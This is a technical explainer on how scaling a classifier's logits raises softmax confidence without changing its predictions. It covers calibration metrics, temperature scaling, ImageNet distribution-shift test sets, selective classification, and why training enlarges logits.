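# How scaling a model's logits raises its confidence without changing its predictions, and what this does to calibration under distribution shift

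## What are logits, confidence and calibration?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as labeling a photograph "dog" or an email "spam". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which also return a probability for every class. People act on those probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence, and a diagnosis system, which should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. Neither system works as intended if the network assigns 99% probability to predictions that are right 60% of the time.

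A network computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 raises the top probability but keeps the ranking of the classes the same. Accuracy (the share of answers that are right) therefore doesn't change, so anyone who checks only accuracy will miss the rise in confidence.

### From a photograph to a probability

A classifier with three classes, dog, cow and camel, is given a photograph of a dog. The encoder, the long first part of the network, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. The final layer holds a list of weights for each class. It multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the products. The sum is that class's logit, its raw score before the scores are converted into probabilities.

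For example, suppose the encoder produces the features (2, 1), and the final weights are (1, 0) for dog, (0, 1) for cow and (0.5, 0) for camel. The dog logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and the cow and camel logits are both 1. Real networks have hundreds of features or more, and many add a constant to each class's sum, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same.

Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so they cannot serve as probabilities directly. The softmax function fixes this by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

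$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. For the dog photograph, $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, so the sum over the three classes is 12.83. Dog gets a probability of 7.39 / 12.83 = 0.576, and cow and camel get 0.212 each. The model predicts the class with the largest logit, which is dog. Its confidence is the probability of the predicted class, 0.576. The logit gap is the difference between the largest logit and another class's logit, which is 1 for both cow and camel.

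### Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

The softmax formula ensures that the outputs are positive and add up to 1, but it doesn't ensure that a model is right about 58% of the time when its confidence is 0.576. That has to be checked against data.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, a share $p$ of the predictions with confidence $p$ are correct. For example, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. If fewer are correct, the model is overconfident.

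This definition covers only the predicted class. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes stricter versions that also test the probabilities of the other classes, but the top-class version is the most common. Lane also points out that calibration is only meaningful for a group of predictions. A single prediction at 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong, but ten predictions at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right.

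In practice the confidences hardly ever coincide, so researchers sort predictions into groups (usually called bins) with similar confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over these groups, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$ and $n$ the total. Here are ten invented predictions in two groups, one for confidence up to 0.75 and one for anything higher.

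| Group | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.52 | no |
| Lower | 0.57 | yes |
| Lower | 0.63 | no |
| Lower | 0.68 | yes |
| Higher | 0.85 | yes |
| Higher | 0.88 | no |
| Higher | 0.90 | yes |
| Higher | 0.90 | yes |
| Higher | 0.92 | no |
| Higher | 0.95 | yes |

The lower group has an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 2/4 = 0.50, a gap of 0.10. The higher group has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 4/6 = 0.667, a gap of 0.233. Weighting the gaps by group size gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.18. This equals the difference between the model's average confidence (0.78) and its overall accuracy (0.60) because the model is overconfident in both groups. If it had been underconfident in the lower group, the two gaps still would not have cancelled, because ECE takes the absolute value of each one. Overconfidence and underconfidence within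 the same group do cancel.

ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped. If each of the ten predictions has its own group, every group has an accuracy of 0 or 1, and the same ten predictions have an ECE of 0.41. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat this dependence as ECE's major limitation and note that it makes the measure sensitive to small test sets. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups, mostly on test sets of thousands of examples, where the effect is milder.

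### Why a low ECE can mislead

Suppose another model gave the same ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.60. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the four mistakes because it is the same for every answer.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that ECE can even rank an uninformative forecaster above a perfect one. In their example, each case has its own true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A forecaster who states the true probabilities gets an ECE of at least 1/3, because no two forecasts are the same, so each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Grouping nearby forecasts together reduces this error, but the bias remains because replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts never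 increases the ECE on any sample.

The Brier score and log loss avoid this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. Both are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

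Lane shows the difference with two classifiers on a dataset split evenly between two classes. One always gives the first class a probability of 50%. The other gives it 80% for half the cases and 20% for the rest, and these probabilities match the actual rates. Both have an ECE of zero, but the expected Brier score is 0.25 for the constant classifier and 0.16 for the informative one (lower is better).

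Log loss punishes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calculates the penalty for giving a probability of 0.99 to something that then doesn't happen as 0.98 on the Brier score, which can't exceed 1 in this two-outcome form, and 4.6 in log loss, which has no upper limit. The difference also affects training, because most classifiers are trained to minimise log loss, under the name cross-entropy. Both scores combine accuracy and calibration into a single number, so a drop in log loss does not by itself show which of the two improved. Most studies therefore report ECE next to accuracy, and the careful ones add a proper score.

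### ImageNet and its variants

A model's calibration depends on the data it is measured on. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) makes this point about language models that grade answers. Such a model can be correct on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8 in one distribution, but not in another. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or calibrated on and the data it meets in use. Data like the training data are called in-distribution, and data that differ from them are called out-of-distribution.

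A distribution shift can reduce accuracy because classifiers pick up cues that happen to work on the training data. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of tortoises and sea turtles. People mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a network can do well by looking at the background, but it can then mistake a tortoise in the water for a sea turtle.

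Much of the evidence on shift comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers have since built several test sets that keep some or all of ImageNet's classes but change the pictures. The sizes below come from *U-JEPA* (2026).

| Test set | Images | Classes | What differs from ImageNet |
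|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, collected by a similar procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | Sketches in place of photographs |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, cartoons, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Unedited photographs that a standard network got wrong |

Many studies add ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in cluttered scenes and at unusual poses, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

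These shifts differ a lot in strength. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNet-V2 as a natural change in how people sampled and collected the pictures, and ImageNet-Sketch as a strong change of style. ImageNet-R is also a strong shift, partly by design. Annotators for the original ImageNet were instructed to accept "photos only", whereas Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, searched Flickr for words such as "origami", "tattoo" and "graffiti". ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from the 200 classes in ImageNet-R and 63.9% of the renditions.

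ImageNet-A is a special case because its makers chose images that models got wrong. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs from public sites and discarded every one that their ResNet-50 models classified correctly. For dragonflies, this filter reduced 81,413 downloads to 8,925, and the final set has 80. A ResNet-50 therefore scores low by design. The result for DenseNet-121 is more informative, because that network played no part in the filtering and still got only about 2% right, while the graduate students who assembled the set got about 90% by the paper's estimate. Later models have closed much of that gap. By 2021, a large version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match web pictures with their captions, reached 77%.

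### Fine-tuning, weight averaging and output ensembles

Few people now train a classifier from scratch. Most instead take a model already trained on a large and varied collection and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset for their task. Fine-tuning can change every parameter or only the weights of the final layer. It usually raises accuracy on the chosen dataset, but sometimes lowers it on others. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning only CLIP's final layer on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4%, but lowered its average accuracy over the four variants in the table and ObjectNet from 73.3% to 71.8%.

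Weight averaging merges two or more networks into one by averaging their corresponding parameters, and is meant to keep the benefits of each. Wortsman and colleagues average a model's parameters from before fine-tuning, $\theta_0$, with those from after, $\theta_1$. The merged network has the parameters $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1$, and they recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing better is known. Averaging every layer of two unrelated networks typically produces a network no better than one with random parameters. Averaging tends to work when the networks share part of their training history, as a model and its fine-tuned version do.

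An output ensemble keeps the networks separate, runs each on the same input, and averages their logits or probabilities. Running two members therefore takes twice as much compute as running one, whereas a weight-averaged network takes no more than either of its parents. If fine-tuning has changed only the final layer, averaging the weights gives the same results as averaging the logits, but if the encoders also differ, the results differ.

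### Same answers, different confidence

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same logits as the dog photograph, 2, 1 and 1, and compares them with the logits of a second model, which are five times as large at 10, 5 and 5. Both models pick the first class, but the first model's confidence is 0.576 and the second's is 0.99. If the second model's logits were five times the first's for every picture in a test set, the two models would make the same mistakes and have exactly the same accuracy.

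Gaps of this kind occur in real networks. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes, and measured an ECE of 16.53%. They then divided all its logits by one number fitted on held-out labelled pictures, a correction known as temperature scaling. This reduced the ECE to 1.26% without changing the predicted class of any picture.

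## Why does multiplying the logits raise confidence but leave the predicted class alone?

The softmax function responds only to the gaps between logits. Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels the sum at the bottom of the formula and leaves

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{z_i - z_j}$$

Adding 100 to every logit therefore doesn't change the probabilities, but multiplying every logit by a scale factor β does, because every gap becomes β times as wide. In the dog photograph, the dog logit is 1 above the cow logit, so dog is 2.72 times as probable as cow. Multiplying all the logits by 5 widens the gap to 5, which makes dog 148 times as probable as cow.

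Multiplying the logits by a positive β keeps them in the same order. Since 2 is greater than 1, 2β is greater than β, so dog still has the largest logit and remains the predicted class. A negative β would reverse the order and a β of zero would make all the classes tie, so β must be positive.

### Why the top probability rises

Let $g_k$ be the logit gap between the top class and class $k$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the top class's exponential gives the confidence at scale β:

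$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq \text{top}} e^{-\beta g_k}}$$

No gap is negative, so raising β shrinks every term in the sum except those for classes that tie with the top one, which stay at 1. The confidence therefore rises unless all the classes tie, in which case it stays at 1 divided by the number of classes.

A derivative gives the speed of the rise. The logarithm of the top probability is $\beta z_{\text{top}}$ minus the logarithm of $\sum_k e^{\beta z_k}$. Differentiating the first part by β gives $z_{\text{top}}$. Differentiating the second gives $\bar z$, the mean logit when each class counts in proportion to its current probability. Multiplying by $p_{\text{top}}$ turns the derivative of the logarithm into the derivative of the probability:

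$$\frac{dp_{\text{top}}}{d\beta} = p_{\text{top}}\,(z_{\text{top}} - \bar z), \qquad \bar z = \sum_k p_k z_k$$

The largest logit can't be below the mean, and it equals the mean only if all the classes tie. For the dog photograph at β = 1, the mean logit is 0.576 × 2 + 0.424 × 1 = 1.576, so the slope is 0.576 × (2 − 1.576) = 0.244. At β = 5 the slope is only 0.013, because the probability is already close to 1.

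| Scale factor β | Temperature T | Dog | Cow and camel, each | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.356 | 0.322 | 1.098 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.452 | 0.274 | 1.068 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.666 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |

The β = 5 row is Lin and colleagues' example, with 0.987 where they round to 0.99. The last column is explained below.

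The derivative has the same form for every other class. As the scale factor goes up, a class gains probability if its logit is above the mean and loses probability if it is below. *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps* (Qian, Liang and Adams, 2025) describes the same split when the scale factor goes down, with classes above some cutoff losing probability and classes at or below it gaining.

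The gap between two classes' probabilities can shrink even as the gap between their logits grows. Suppose the logits are 5, 2 and 0. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 doubles every logit gap, but the second class's probability falls from 0.171 to 0.047 and the third's from 0.063 to 0.006. The gap between those two probabilities shrinks from 0.108 to 0.041 because most of the probability of both classes has moved to the top class.

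### From a uniform guess to certainty

As β approaches zero, all the logits approach zero and the probabilities become equal, so a 1,000-class ImageNet model would give each class a probability near 0.001. As β grows without limit, the probability of the top class approaches 1. If two classes tie for the top, the probability of each approaches 0.5.

Between these limits the model's uncertainty falls steadily. Entropy is a common measure of uncertainty, defined as $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally (1.099 for three classes, using natural logarithms). Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that

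$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\text{Var}(z)$$

where $\text{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the logits, again with each class weighted by its probability. A variance can't be negative, so entropy never rises with β.

Substituting the softmax formula into the definition of entropy gives $H = \log \sum_k e^{\beta z_k} - \beta \bar z$. The derivative of the first term with respect to $\beta$ is $\bar z$, and the derivative of the second is $-\bar z - \beta \text{Var}(z)$, because the mean logit grows at a rate equal to the variance. The two means cancel, leaving $dH/d\beta = -\beta \text{Var}(z)$. Dabah and Tirer had proved the same result in 2025 with a longer argument.

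Mattei and Loureiro also point to a stronger result that goes back to work by Marshall and Olkin in 1965. For any $m$, the total probability of the $m$ most probable classes never falls when β rises. This property, known as majorisation, implies that the top probability ($m = 1$) never falls, and that entropy and most other reasonable measures of uncertainty never rise.

Multiplying the logits by a larger β makes each prediction more certain, but it can make the average prediction over many inputs more evenly spread across the classes. For example, suppose a two-class model favours class A by a logit gap of 10 on half the inputs and class B by a gap of 0.5 on the other half. At β = 1 the model gives class A an average probability of 0.69. At β = 10 the average is 0.50, because the predictions of B have become nearly certain too. This matters to anyone who adds up predicted probabilities to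 estimate how common a class is.

Mattei and Loureiro also recall that, among all probability distributions with a chosen entropy, changing the temperature gives the one closest to the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). In one of their examples, the original probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a β of about 0.37 gives an entropy of 0.9. In another, the original probabilities are much flatter, at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and reaching the same entropy takes a β of about 3.98.

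### Why scaling two layers by λ scales the logits by λ²

A model's logits can be large because its final weights are large, its features are large, or both. Lin and colleagues represent an overconfident model by multiplying the final weights and features by the same layer multiplier λ. Each logit is a sum of products of a weight and a feature, so it becomes λ² times as large.

The dog photograph has features (2, 1) and dog weights (1, 0). With λ = √5 ≈ 2.236, the features become (4.47, 2.24) and the dog weights (2.24, 0). The dog logit is 4.47 × 2.24 ≈ 10, and the cow and camel logits are both 5. Each layer grew by a factor of λ, so the logits grew by a factor of β = λ² = 5. Lin and colleagues use λ to study weight averaging, where it matters that both the features and the weights are too large.

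Many real networks add a constant, called a bias, to each class's logit, and this can break the λ² rule. If λ multiplies the weights and features but not the biases, the logits no longer grow in proportion and the predicted class can change. Suppose the products sum to 2 for dog and 1 for cow, and cow has a bias of 1.5. Cow wins by 2.5 to 2. After scaling with λ = √5, dog has 10 and cow has 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so dog wins. If λ also multiplies the bias, cow has 5 + 3.35 = 8.35 and dog still wins. To keep the logits in proportion, the bias must be multiplied by λ², the same factor as the products.

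A normalisation layer removes λ from the features, because it shifts and rescales each input's features to a fixed average and spread before they reach the final weights. The features (2, 1) have an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they become (1, −1). The larger features (4.47, 2.24) also become (1, −1), so the logits grow only by the λ in the final weights. CLIP similarly divides each picture's features by their length. In such networks, the size of the features before normalisation doesn't affect confidence, and whatever follows the normalisation sets the scale of the logits.

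Multiplying the final logits by a positive number can't change the predicted class, however the network produced them. The two exceptions only affect which changes inside a network are equivalent to multiplying its logits.

Mattei and Loureiro note that a user can get the same result without the logits by raising each probability to the power β and dividing by the sum of the results. For the dog photograph, 0.576 to the fifth power is 0.0635, and 0.212 to the fifth power is 0.00043 for each of the other two classes. Dividing 0.0635 by the total of 0.0643 gives 0.987 again. This works because the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

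### The only linear correction that keeps every prediction

Temperature scaling uses one number for all classes. Guo and colleagues also tested two more flexible methods. Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old logits plus a constant. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, that meant fitting 10,000 multipliers and 100 constants on 5,000 images. On a 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling reduced ECE to 1.26%, but matrix scaling gave an ECE of 25.49%, which was worse than no correction. Vector scaling, which has one multiplier and one constant per class, reached 1.32%. Its fitted multipliers were generally nearly equal, so it was close to temperature scaling.

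Matrix scaling can also change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that any linear correction that never does so is just temperature scaling. Their argument feeds simple logits into a correction and checks which outputs have to tie. With three classes it goes as follows:

1. If all three logits are 0, the classes tie, so the corrected logits must tie too. The three constants are therefore equal.
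2. If the logits are (1, 1, 1), all three outputs must tie. If they are (1, 0, 1), the first and third must tie. The only difference between these inputs is the second class's logit, so that logit must contribute equally to the first and third outputs. The same holds for each of the other classes: its logit adds the same amount to both of its rivals' outputs.
3. A class's logit can add something extra to its own output. Because the outputs for (1, 1, 1) tie, this extra amount is the same for all three classes. Call it β.
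4. If the logits are (1, 0, 0), the first class has to win, so β is positive.

Everything other than β adds the same amount to all three outputs, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the effect is the same as multiplying the original logits by β.

The theorem requires the correction to preserve the prediction for every possible set of logits. A matrix fitted to one dataset could leave every prediction there unchanged, and any changes it did make could include improvements. Mattei and Loureiro therefore recommend temperature scaling particularly for very accurate classifiers, which have more correct predictions to lose. A more flexible correction that still keeps every prediction has to be nonlinear. Qian and colleagues fit one, a curve that never reverses the order of the logits.

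### How a temperature is fitted

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea of multiplying logits by a constant to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test two-class forecasts. Cox multiplied the logarithm of each forecast's odds by a number β and estimated the β that best matched the outcomes. A β of 1 fits a calibrated forecaster, while an estimate above 1 means the forecasts vary too little and one below 1 means they vary too much. Medical researchers still use versions of this test. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use for calibration when they proposed temperature scaling for neural networks in 2017. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in each of its possible states, and a higher temperature spreads the probability over more states.

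To fit a temperature, a researcher runs the trained network on labelled examples it wasn't trained on, stores the logits, and then searches for the β that gives the lowest log loss on these examples. The network's own parameters stay fixed.

The slope of the log loss with respect to β is the average over examples of $\bar z$ minus the logit of the true class, where $\bar z$ is the mean logit weighted by the model's probabilities at that β. At the best β the slope is zero, so the average logit of the true class equals the average $\bar z$. The second derivative is the average variance of the logits under the same probabilities, which can't be negative, so the loss is convex in β and a simple search will find the minimum. Guo and colleagues needed about 10 steps and a fraction of a second.

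Suppose a model gives each of ten pictures the logits 10, 5 and 5, in some order, and its top class is right for seven of them. Its confidence is always 0.987, its accuracy is 0.7 and its log loss is 1.51. The average logit of the true class is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. The average of the logits weighted by the model's probabilities is also 8.5 if its confidence is 0.7. Multiplying the logits by β = 0.308, which is the same as using a temperature of 3.25, lowers the confidence to 0.7 and the log loss to 0.82.

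Suppose another model gives the same answers with the logits 2, 1 and 1. Its confidence is 0.576, which is too low, and its best β is 1.54, exactly five times the first model's. Fitting a temperature removes any common factor in the logits, so models that differ only by such a factor, like these two, produce identical probabilities after fitting.

As an alternative to minimising log loss, Mattei and Loureiro describe a method by Clarté and colleagues that picks the β at which average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out examples. Accuracy doesn't depend on β, so the target stays fixed during the search. In the ten-picture example, both methods give the same β.

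Temperature scaling reduced the ECE in nearly every case Guo and colleagues tried. On ImageNet, the ECE fell from 6.28% to 1.99% for a 161-layer DenseNet and from 5.48% to 1.86% for a 152-layer ResNet. The exception was Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already low and rose slightly from 0.85% to 0.91%. Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used to fit the temperature came from the same distribution as the test examples.

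### Why a perfect score gives no finite answer

If the network gets every held-out example right, no β minimizes the log loss, because the loss on a correct prediction keeps falling as the confidence rises. If all ten pictures have the logits 2, 1 and 1 and are classified correctly, the loss is 0.551 at β = 1, 0.013 at β = 5 and 0.00009 at β = 10. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the search pushes β towards infinity and the temperature towards zero.

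A single wrong answer is enough to keep the loss from falling indefinitely as β grows. The loss on that answer grows roughly in proportion to β, while further reductions in the loss on the right answers become tiny. With the same logits, the loss is lowest at β = 5.3 when 99 of 100 answers are right, and at β = 7.6 when 999 of 1,000 are right.

A perfect score can mean that the labels follow from the inputs without exception, in which case full confidence is correct. Mattei and Loureiro think it more likely that the held-out set was too small. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 20 examples in a row right. Fitting a temperature to those 20 examples would push the model to 100% confidence, making it more overconfident than before. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either capping β at 1, so that the correction can only lower confidence, or smoothing the labels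 slightly, so that a perfect score is impossible.

### Rescaling can change which answers look safest

Scaling keeps the order of the classes for each input, but it can change the order of the inputs by confidence. Take two inputs:

| Input | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A: one rival with a logit gap of 0.5, other classes far behind | 0.622 | 0.818 |
| B: four rivals, each with a gap of 1.5 | 0.528 | 0.957 |

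At β = 1 the model is more confident about A, and at β = 3 it is more confident about B. Both confidences equal 0.667 at β = 1.39. B has lower confidence at β = 1 because it shares probability with four competing classes. As β grows, the number of competing classes matters less and the logit gap to the nearest one matters more, and B has the wider gap. With only two classes, each prediction has only one gap, so the order of the confidences can't change.

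The order of cases by confidence matters for selective classification, in which a model answers when its confidence is high and passes the other cases to a person or another system. If the order changes, the person sees a different set of cases, even if the number stays the same.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested this on 84 ImageNet classifiers. In each of ten random splits, they tuned each correction on 5,000 validation pictures and tested it on the other 45,000. Their score averages the error rate over every possible share of answered pictures. They rescaled it so that 0 means every mistake has lower confidence than every correct answer, and 1 means the confidence order is random.

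The clearest case was EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network with very poor confidence ordering. Its error rate never fell below 5%, however many pictures it was allowed to skip. Its scores were as follows:

| Confidence measure | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, unscaled | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Temperature fitted to log loss | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Temperature fitted to the ordering itself | 0.196 | 0.184 |
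| Largest logit after normalising each picture's logits | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The usual temperature gave a modest improvement, and a temperature chosen to improve the ordering gave a much bigger one. The method in the last row divides each picture's logits by a measure of their overall size, so every picture gets its own scale. With this method, EfficientNet-V2-XL could answer 55.3% of the pictures at a 2% error rate. None of these methods helped VGG16, an older and less accurate network.

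Cattelan and Silva could meaningfully improve how 58 of the 84 models ordered their answers. These models tended to be underconfident, though Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to be the cause. The models with the highest confidence tended to order their answers well already. A higher β helps an underconfident model because it reduces the influence of the many unlikely classes. They suspect that the underconfidence comes from label smoothing and mixup, which train a network on targets less certain than a single correct class, but they hadn't yet tested this.

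The improvement carried over to ImageNet-V2, where a ResNet-50's accuracy was 69.8%, down from 80.8% on ordinary ImageNet. By skipping some pictures, the model could get back to 80.8% accuracy while answering 76.2% of the pictures using its unscaled confidence, or 78.7% using normalised logits. Tuning a single temperature to improve the ordering made no difference here.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) is less optimistic about simple corrections. It concludes that monotone corrections, including temperature scaling, do little for selective classification because they rarely change the ranking of the inputs. In its experiments, only corrections that also use the model's features improved the ranking meaningfully. The VGG16 results fit this conclusion, but the EfficientNet results don't. The two papers disagree less than they seem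 to, because fitting the temperature to log loss, as is usual, gave EfficientNet-V2-XL only about a third of the improvement that a single temperature could give it. Changes in ranking are always possible with three or more classes, but how much they matter depends on the model, and a temperature that gives good calibration can be a poor choice for ranking.

### Extreme scales can imitate robustness

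Very large or very small scale factors β also make the probabilities almost insensitive to the input. If the dog logit changes by a small amount, the dog probability p changes by about β × p × (1 − p) times that amount. For the dog photograph, this multiplier is 0.244 at β = 1. At β = 20 it is less than one ten-millionth, because p is almost exactly 1. At β = 0.01 it is 0.002, because β itself is so small.

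Multiplying the logits affects tests of adversarial robustness, which measure whether small, deliberate changes to an input can make a model give a wrong answer. Many automated tests look for such changes by measuring how the model's probabilities respond. If the probabilities barely move, the search has little to guide it and often fails, even though the harmful changes still exist.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the logits of a film-review classifier after training. Its accuracy on unmodified reviews stayed at 88.96%, while its average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98% in one version and fell to almost exactly 50%, the minimum for two classes, in another. The extremely confident version appeared far more robust to adversarial attacks than the original, but most of the apparent gain disappeared once they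 corrected the temperature and repeated the tests.

Training can produce an extreme logit scale as a side effect. Raina and colleagues found that some forms of adversarial training, which is meant to make models robust, produced nearly 100% average confidence. They traced this to a step that normalises the gradients, and adding that step to ordinary training had the same effect. They recommend adjusting the temperature in every robustness test, since a model can otherwise get a better result without becoming any harder to fool.

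## Why do training and fine-tuning make logits larger?

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its log loss, or cross-entropy. A softmax probability never quite reaches 1, so the loss stays above zero even when the prediction is correct. Scaling up the logits then lowers the loss without changing the prediction.

### What a larger scale gains and what it costs

The table gives the loss for the logits 2, 1 and 1 at two scales, first for a picture whose true class has the largest logit, then for one whose true class has a logit of 1.

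| True class | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top class | 0.551 | 0.013 | −0.538 |
| One of the two rivals | 1.551 | 5.013 | +3.462 |

Moving from β = 1 to β = 5 raises the loss on one wrong answer by as much as it lowers the combined loss on about 6.4 correct ones. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if the network gets fewer than about 13.5% of its examples wrong.

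A network usually makes fewer mistakes on its training examples than on new ones, so the scale that minimizes its training loss is too large for new data. Suppose every picture produces these three logits in some order, and the network is right on 99% of its training pictures and 90% of new ones. The best scale β is 5.3 for the training pictures and 2.9 for the new ones. At β = 5.3, the network's confidence on new pictures is 0.99 and its loss on them is 0.54, compared with a loss of 0.39 at β = 2.9.

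Individual training steps also push toward larger logits. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the picture shows a dog, the derivatives at β = 1 are 0.576 − 1 = −0.424 for dog and 0.212 each for cow and camel. A gradient descent step therefore raises the dog logit and lowers the other two, which widens the gap. At β = 5 the dog derivative is only −0.013, but it is still negative, and it never reaches exactly zero for finite logits.

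### Training data with no best scale

A dataset is linearly separable if some set of weights classifies every example in it correctly. Doubling those weights lowers the loss on every example, so no finite weights minimise it. Similarly, no finite β minimises the held-out loss when a model classifies every held-out example correctly. The optimiser can keep enlarging the weights for as long as training runs.

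The growth is slow. For a model with a single weight $w$ and a single example whose loss is roughly $e^{-w}$, each small step of gradient descent raises $w$ in proportion to $e^{-w}$, so $w \approx \log t$ after $t$ steps, up to a constant. Ignoring that constant, the weight is about 4.6 after 100 steps, 9.2 after 10,000 and 13.8 after a million, while the loss falls like $1/t$.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same law holds for any linearly separable dataset. The length of the weight vector grows like $\log t$, and its direction approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest training examples. Those examples determine the direction because they have the smallest logit gaps. The loss shrinks exponentially with the gap, so eventually almost all of the gradient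 comes from them. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the convergence result to large step sizes.

Late training therefore increases the norm of the weights and also slightly changes their direction, and the change in direction can improve accuracy. For almost every dataset, the distance between the current and final directions shrinks only like $1/\log t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scale and direction separately in late training.

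On held-out data, the loss eventually rises. If the final direction misclassifies even one validation example, the logit gap on that example keeps growing on the wrong side, and the validation loss grows like $\log t$. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, and kept going long after it had learned the training set:

| Epoch | Length of final weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
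|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The final weights doubled in length. The network made fewer mistakes, but its validation loss more than doubled because it became so confident in the remaining ones. If nearly all of the validation loss came from the mistakes, the average loss per mistake was about 4 at epoch 50 and 13 at epoch 4,000. These losses correspond to probabilities for the true class of about 2% and about two in a million.

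Soudry and colleagues say the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they advise watching the validation error instead. That is reasonable for someone who only needs the predicted class, but for someone who acts on the probabilities, the network at epoch 4,000 is probably worse than it was earlier in training, despite its better accuracy.

The theorem covers linear classifiers, and it applies to a deep network's final layer only if the features stop changing and are separable. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, didn't approach the maximum-margin direction in a small example. The weights grow whichever direction they approach, because any optimiser that drives the loss to zero on separable data has to make the logit gaps grow without limit.

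### When training does little except scale

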